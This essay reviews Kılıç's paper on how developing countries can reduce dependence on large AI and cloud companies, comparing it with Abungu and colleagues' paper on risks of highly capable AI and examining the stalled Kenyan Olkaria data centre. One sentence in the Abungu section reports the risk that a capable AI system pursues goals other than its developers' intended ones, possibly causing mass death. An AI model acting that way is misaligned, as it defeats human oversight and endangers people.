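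Kılıç now focuses on this pressure. She told Rudnitzki and colleagues that promises not to discriminate against American companies can prevent almost any regulation of digital services. A law on search engines, for example, would in practice apply almost only to American companies, so Washington could call it discriminatory. A government could answer that a size threshold treats all companies alike, but it would have to make that case while facing tariffs. In March 2025 Kılıç feared that countries would adopt AI laws that did not suit them, but a year later some were struggling to adopt any AI laws at all.

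### Do developing countries have their own reasons to worry about advanced AI?

Three months before Kılıç's paper, CIGI published one with very different priorities. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) look at systems that can do economically valuable work at or above human level, which they expected within five to ten years. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, a Kenyan AI safety research group where Marie Victoire Iradukunda was a research fellow.

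They describe six dangers that could especially harm developing countries. Companies in rich countries could automate work they now send abroad. Armed groups could get more destructive weapons, and repressive governments could watch and silence critics more cheaply. AI systems could manipulate people who trust technology and have had little schooling, and could spread Western values at the expense of local cultures. Finally, a very capable system might not pursue the goals its developers intended, which could cause mass death or even human extinction.

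Like Kılıç, Abungu and colleagues find that many developing countries lack data protection laws or struggle to implement them, and they expect rich countries to capture most of the economic gains. On these points they differ in emphasis. Kılıç wants governments to build local capacity, while Abungu and colleagues want them to appoint experts on highly capable AI and form coalitions to press Western governments and leading companies. A government could do both, but both require skilled officials, and Abungu and colleagues stress that these are scarce.

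Kılıç treats talk of long-term risk mainly as part of the companies' strategy, whereas Abungu and colleagues take the risk seriously and argue that general concern about AI is not enough. If they are right, a country could follow all of Kılıç's advice and still be harmed by a system built in California. They think domestic regulation would be of limited use, because people can get round blocks on foreign services and the data centres may be outside the country. They also wrote that, to their knowledge, no regulator in the Global South had yet investigated the use of AI in its society. Brazil's order to Meta five months earlier is close to a counterexample, and it shows that a large country can influence at least how a foreign company trains its models.

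Kılıç's model for catching up is South Korea, which began by exporting goods made with cheap labour. This model also conflicts with the work of Abungu and colleagues, who expect AI and robots to make cheap labour much less valuable. A country starting now might then be unable to earn money from simple manufacturing while it builds up research and skills. This possibility threatens Kılıç's programme more than any trade clause does, but she does not address it.

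The papers also differ on whether local models would help. Kılıç recommends starting with small national models. Abungu and colleagues doubt that further training on local data can remove Western values from a model, partly because developers shape its behaviour using people's ratings of its answers. They cite a study that linked this method to more secular answers in one of OpenAI's models. Kılıç's position is stronger, because researchers have undone much of a model's trained behaviour with small amounts of further training. A model's values are therefore probably easier to change than Abungu and colleagues suggest.

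Abungu and colleagues pay more attention to the danger from governments themselves. They cite reports that Uganda and Zimbabwe have used AI surveillance against journalists, politicians and activists. More policy space would give such governments more freedom to do this, and a state-owned cloud could make it easier. Kılıç wants civil society, workers and local communities to help design AI policy. This is a partial answer, but it depends on governments letting them take part, and governments in the countries where surveillance is worst probably won't.

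### Who should write the rules?

In 2026, the American government directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Kerry, 2026, *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*). This is a new example for both papers. For Kılıç's readers, it shows the risk of relying on foreign suppliers. For Abungu and colleagues, it is a reason to seek influence over the governments and companies that make such decisions, since even a country with its own AI industry would have had no say in this one.

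The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries in Geneva, published an argument close to Kılıç's in May 2026. In *The Digital Trade Data Heist*, Rangel, Vipra and Wallach (2026) write that trade rules modelled on USMCA restrict how governments can regulate data transfers and storage, even as more governments want to regulate them for privacy, security, taxation and competition in AI. This support is only partly independent, because Lori Wallach ran the trade programme at Public Citizen while Kılıç worked there. Costa dos Anjos makes a related argument about AI law in *The "Brussels Effect" and beyond*, that each jurisdiction needs its own framework.

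India and Pakistan have challenged the WTO e-commerce agreement because the full membership had not accepted it. Requiring everyone's consent protects countries that the larger powers might otherwise ignore, but it also lets one government block rules that many poorer ones want. Benin, Burkina Faso and Laos had chosen to take part in the agreement.

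## How does she think a country can reduce its dependence on large technology companies?

Even with good trade rules and a suitable AI law, a government would have to rent its computing, and most of the CIGI paper deals with this problem. Kılıç wants the state to get a country's companies, universities and agencies working together so that they can build some AI without Microsoft, Amazon or Google. She would have them start with small models.

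### Why do national AI strategies deepen dependence?

Besides having more compute than newcomers, the large companies hold valuable data, hire many of the best researchers and run the cloud platforms through which most AI products reach customers. Kılıç adds that they steer the development of the tools programmers use, so that new software fits their own platforms. A start-up that trains its model on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, will probably learn Azure's tools and sell to companies already on Azure. Moving away then costs more each year, even if another supplier has cheaper chips.

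She doesn't think free models end a country's dependence on large technology companies. She accuses companies of "open washing", or advertising a model as open while keeping control of it. Her example is Meta's Llama 3, which developers could download, but only on restrictive terms. Users of a free model also need computers to run it on.

Kılıç thinks that when schools, hospitals and ministries adopt AI, this mostly brings new customers to the large cloud companies, though many governments assume that local innovation will follow. She may underrate adoption, since Lundvall's theory of innovation, on which she relies, gives the users of a technology a large part in improving it. A hospital that has used a diagnostic tool for two years knows much better what to ask a local company to build. Her complaint is fairer where the foreign supplier keeps all the know-how and the hospital learns only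 how to operate the tool.

Kılıç has doubts even about programmes that provide public computing power. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers access to powerful computers and data. She calls it more "an extension of industry-dependent resources" than a challenge to the large companies. The pilot, which began in 2024, did rely partly on computing donated by Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Donated computing still helps a university that has no chips of its own, but the university can't rely on getting it.

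The EU's AI Factories offer start-ups and researchers time on public supercomputers, along with data and technical help. Kılıç worries about what happens after training. A company trains a model occasionally but has to run it every time a customer asks a question, and she expects successful start-ups to turn to the big clouds for that. Mistral, a French start-up, partly fits her account. It used the EU-backed supercomputer Leonardo while making its first model in 2023, and by February 2024 it was selling its best model through Microsoft's Azure cloud. But in 2025 it announced its own computing service, so a company that can raise enough money may be able to leave the big clouds later.

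In January 2025 the British government published a plan to increase publicly controlled AI compute 20-fold by 2030 and create a National Data Library, which would let researchers and companies use government data. Kılıç finds the plan promising on paper but asks who will benefit most from the data. If American companies train models on British public records and sell the results back to British hospitals, the library could make Britain more dependent. The 20-fold increase is also less impressive than it sounds, because Britain started with very little public compute.

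### The national innovation system and her five measures

Kılıç thinks a country should build up its whole national innovation system, not just buy chips. Following the innovation researchers Jan Fagerberg and Gernot Hutschenreiter, she says policy has to supply knowledge, skills, demand, finance and suitable institutions together. Without local demand for AI, for example, a country that buys a supercomputer will train good engineers who then leave for jobs in California.

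She proposes five measures, and the first is to fit policy to local needs. Officials seldom know what local companies can do, so they have to keep asking the companies, without letting the best-connected ones write the policy. As an example of failure, she cites countries that copied the GDPR but could not enforce it.

The next step is to set priorities that build domestic capability. A country should pay for the research and training it wants, and link universities to small companies to develop skilled workers. Kılıç warns against chasing only high-tech jobs, because a country still needs nurses and plumbers. Her best example is the American manufacturing institutes, each of which specialises in one technology and brings together companies, universities and laboratories. A small company often can't tell which laboratory is competent, or whether a partner will steal its ideas. The institute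 vouches for the partners and draws up a shared technical plan. Kılıç puts the number of institutes at 45, but that was President Obama's target, and the federal network has had fewer than 20. She thinks similar bodies could give local AI developers compute and clean data. She also wants governments to buy from local suppliers where their trade commitments allow it. This may help more, since a first large customer is often what a start-up most needs.

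She also wants public money for AI research. Companies used to leave basic research to universities, but the large technology companies now do much of it themselves, and only rich universities can afford the computing to keep up. Kılıç would fund subjects she thinks the companies neglect, such as defensive cybersecurity, privacy and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Interpretability is a weak example, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have some of the largest teams working on it. Her case for independent testing is stronger, because companies have an interest in their own models scoring well. She also likes the idea of a national research cloud, as long as it does not become a subsidy for the companies that supply it.

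Kılıç points to Finland as an example of how to reorganise public institutions. Its prime minister chaired a Research and Innovation Council in which public bodies and private companies reviewed innovation policy together. She credits this sort of coordination with helping Finland build its telecommunications industry, but records that the council lost influence and that Nokia, the country's largest company, declined. Because the council existed during both the industry's growth and Nokia's decline, it is hard to know how much it contributed. A prime minister who chairs such a council can at least stop ministries from working against each other, for example if the education ministry wants to sign a ten-year cloud contract while the industry ministry is trying to build an alternative.

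Her last measure is to align trade, industrial and competition policy. She wants competition authorities to use existing law against companies that favour their own products or force customers to buy two products together. She prefers blocking a merger, or making a company sell part of its business, to rules about behaviour, which are hard to monitor and easy to get round. Such remedies work well when a large company tries to buy a promising local start-up, but less well against the looser partnerships common in AI. In March 2025 the British competition authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, although Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.

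### What happened to the Kenyan data centre?

Kılıç's example of the wrong way to build capacity is a $1 billion investment package in Kenya, announced during President William Ruto's visit to Washington in May 2024. She attributes it to Microsoft, but according to the announcement by G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, G42 was to arrange the money and build a data centre with its partners. The site was Olkaria, where Kenya generates electricity from underground heat. Global Voices' *From blooms to bytes* (2026) adds that the land belonged to KenGen, the Kenyan electricity company, and that Microsoft would provide the cloud software.

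Governments and companies often call such a data centre "sovereign" because it stands on national soil. Kılıç objects that the foreign owner still holds the "kill switch". At Olkaria, Kenya would have supplied the land and power, but Microsoft could have suspended the service from abroad. She also thinks data centres bring some construction work but very few lasting jobs or skills, while using a lot of energy and water. She gives no figures for the jobs. Location still matters somewhat, because a Kenyan court can send officers to a building in Kenya, but a seized server is of little use without the software and the people who run it.

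She doesn't oppose all data centres, but where governments fund them, she wants conditions that limit environmental harm and build local skills and industry. She also wants each centre to have a specific use in the country's innovation plans. The Kenyan package met many of these conditions on paper. Microsoft and G42 promised renewable power, AI training for all government employees, a laboratory for start-ups and an open-source model in Swahili and English. In return, Kenya would adopt a "cloud-first" policy encouraging public bodies to move their data and computing to the cloud.

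So a government could obtain every condition on Kılıç's list and still have no protection against the kill switch. For that it would need other terms, which she doesn't spell out, such as a right to take over running the centre, copies of essential data held elsewhere, and software that can run on another company's cloud.

The companies never began construction. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reports that Kenya's Treasury did not approve the project in 2025, and that by August of that year officials and Microsoft knew it would miss its May 2026 target. In the spring of 2026 Ruto blamed a lack of electricity, saying that to switch on the data centre "we would need to shut off power for half the country".

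Ruto was describing the largest version of the project. The companies planned to start with 100 megawatts and grow to 1,000, according to Sandy Okoth of the investment agency Invest Kenya, quoted in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). Kenya has about 3,000 megawatts of capacity, and demand peaks at around 2,400. The full project would have taken a third of the capacity, and the first stage about 3 percent. Even the first stage would have drawn more than three times as much power as all the region's operating data centres combined, which used about 30 megawatts by a 2025 industry estimate.

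Money seems to have been the bigger obstacle. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reports that Microsoft and G42 asked the government to commit to paying for a set amount of capacity each year, and that talks broke down when the government could not guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted. Okoth said the guarantees G42 sought would have made taxpayers "de facto liability bearers in a private sector investment". Jaiswal (2026) reported for Reuters that John Tanui, a senior official at the technology ministry, insisted the project was "not failed or withdrawn". In September, Whitehead (2026) still called it Microsoft's "most stalled African project" in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*.

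Kılıç had written that technology companies can play governments off against each other to win concessions, and the request for guaranteed payments fits that description. But Kenya did not agree to the payments. It lost the investment, or at least postponed it, and avoided paying for capacity it might never have used. The case doesn't show that public ownership would have gone better, because a publicly owned data centre of the same size would have needed the same electricity and taxpayers would have carried all of the risk.

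Later news from Nairobi supports her argument more clearly. Since 2019 Microsoft had run an engineering centre there, whose staff worked on products sold worldwide and were going to mentor start-ups under the 2024 package. In October 2026, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported that Microsoft planned to close part of the centre. Employees said the company had told them the whole centre was closing, according to Techweez's *Microsoft Shuts Down Africa Development Centre in Nairobi* (2026). Microsoft confirmed only "proposed changes". Wakoba (2026), in *Microsoft’s Nairobi Engineering Hub Closes, Puts 400 Jobs at Risk*, put the staff at roughly 400, of whom fewer than 10 might remain. Microsoft had already closed its sister centre in Lagos in 2024. Engineers learn far more from building products than customers do from renting servers, and a decision made abroad could end most of the centre's work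 in Kenya.

Other companies are still building there. Digital Realty, an American company, opened a new data centre in Nairobi in September 2026, as allAfrica's *East Africa* (2026) reports, and a subsidiary of Airtel Africa is building a 44-megawatt one nearby. Digital Realty offers space to banks, internet providers and other businesses as well as cloud companies. A Kenyan company can put its own machines in a foreign-owned building and keep control of its software, though it still depends on the landlord for power and access. Kılıç presents a choice between the big clouds and independence, and so leaves out such arrangements, which may be the most realistic ones for a small country.

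### What would her programme cost, and who could carry it out?

Kılıç doesn't estimate what her proposals would cost. She says she is offering the big picture and each proposal deserves its own report. She also grants that the evidence for industrial policy is not definitive, and compares it with education and health care, where governments act on good reasons without complete proof. That is a fair defence of acting under uncertainty. Her advice to learn from "success stories" is riskier, because countries that failed often used the same policies, such as subsidies and support for national champions. She mentions that some Latin American industrial policies failed but doesn't explain why, which is what an official deciding what to copy most needs to know.

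A rough calculation suggests that training a model is not the main expense. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, the model it built R1 on, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time. In May 2026, renting an Nvidia H100, a slightly better chip than DeepSeek used, cost about $13.55 an hour in Africa and $7.32 on average worldwide, according to a cloud-price tracking company quoted by allAfrica. At those prices, the same run would cost about $38 million in Africa, or $20 million at the world average. Many governments could afford that once, and a small model would cost much less.

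This leaves out the failed experiments, the data and the salaries of people American companies also want to hire. The government would also have to pay to run the model for years and to replace it when it fell behind. Kılıç is probably right that many countries could build a modest national model, but it is much harder to keep one good enough that people prefer it to a free foreign chatbot.

Her measures also differ greatly in what a state needs to carry them out. Most countries with a working competition authority could investigate a cloud company's contracts, and almost any finance ministry could refuse to sign a contract that lacks an exit clause. A medium-sized country such as Kenya could also pay a university group to adapt an existing model to Swahili, and have a ministry use it. Public computing on a useful scale needs reliable electricity and funding that continues after a change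 of government. Coordinating these measures across government, as Kılıç recommends, takes skilled officials, whom many poorer countries lack. She says that countries should tailor the measures to their own conditions, but a suggested order for trying them would have been more useful to a poor country.

### Did DeepSeek change the AI race?

Kılıç took R1's success as a sign that newcomers could still compete. She predicted that no single model or country would dominate and that the future of AI would be "multi-model and multinational".

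By late 2026, Kılıç was right that there would be many models, but only partly right that they would come from many nations. The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. The United States and China therefore lead the field, whereas Kılıç wanted systems independent of both countries' technology giants.

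Chinese models have nevertheless made her advice to start small more practical. A university can download one and adapt it for a fraction of the cost of training its own, and no outsider can switch off a copy that runs on the university's machines. A lag of some months hardly matters for translating health leaflets, but it matters much more for defending a bank against hackers who use the newest models. The university also depends on a Chinese company to keep releasing new versions, and has to test for itself whether the model's answers on politically sensitive subjects are truthful.

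American companies did not spend less after R1 was released. Kılıç reports that Microsoft's capital spending reached $14 billion in a single quarter of 2024, 50% more than a year earlier. In October 2026 Fortune reported that the company planned to spend about $170 billion over the year, roughly three times the rate of that quarter. Cheaper methods help small developers, but a company with a hundred times as many chips can use the same methods. A country that measures itself against the leaders will therefore keep falling behind, which is a good argument for Kılıç's advice to choose useful, limited aims.

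### Should countries aim for independence or for better forms of dependence?

In *Steering AI towards the public interest*, Lean summarises Kılıç's paper with approval and mentions proposals for a "Digital Non-Aligned Movement", in which countries would develop technology together outside the influence of the big powers. Working together would help with the cost, but governments would have to agree on where to put the computers and who may use them.

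Luca Belli, who works on technology policy at the FGV law school in Rio de Janeiro, has a less ambitious goal than independence. His paper *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (2026) argues that most countries cannot produce every part of an AI system, from energy and chips to models and skilled people. His goal is agency, which means that a country can still make important choices, such as changing supplier or imposing conditions. Interoperability, meaning that systems from different suppliers work together, makes changing supplier affordable. Openness lets local people inspect and adapt the technology, but Belli warns that a country without the skills to do so remains a passive user.

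Belli proposes judging any "sovereign" project by whether it increases a country's ability to choose, reduces lock-in and stays open without creating new weaknesses. The Olkaria plan would probably have failed on lock-in, because Kenya would have encouraged its public bodies to use the cloud while the new centre ran only on Azure. It might have passed if government software had been required to run elsewhere too. In both cases the project would fail Kılıç's test, which is whether the system is independent of the large companies. Belli's test is more useful to an official negotiating a contract, because it gives the official something to ask for.

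Kılıç can fairly reply, though, that the ability to switch providers is worth little unless some of them are outside the United States, whether at home or in other countries. A ministry that can move between Microsoft, Amazon and Google still depends on companies subject to one government. If the American order that cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models had covered cloud services, the ministry would have lost access to all three. Belli accepts much of this. He writes that interoperability needs real alternatives and that industrial policy has to help create them, and he recommends that states buy compute jointly and share research networks. He also admits that rivalry and unequal capabilities make such cooperation hard to sustain.

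Countries that supply AI and countries that receive it could also manage the dependence together. For example, a supplier government could promise notice before restricting a service, and the receiving government could promise to protect the technology from theft. The Kenyan deal included some cooperation of this kind. The American and Emirati governments helped draft the letter of intent, and the parties agreed to seek contractual and technical assurances for cloud services that Kenya would use from the Emirates in the meantime. Such promises are cheaper than a national cloud and could take effect much sooner. But the supplier loses little by breaking them unless the other country has something it needs, so Kenya would still want a copy of its data and a model it could run at home.
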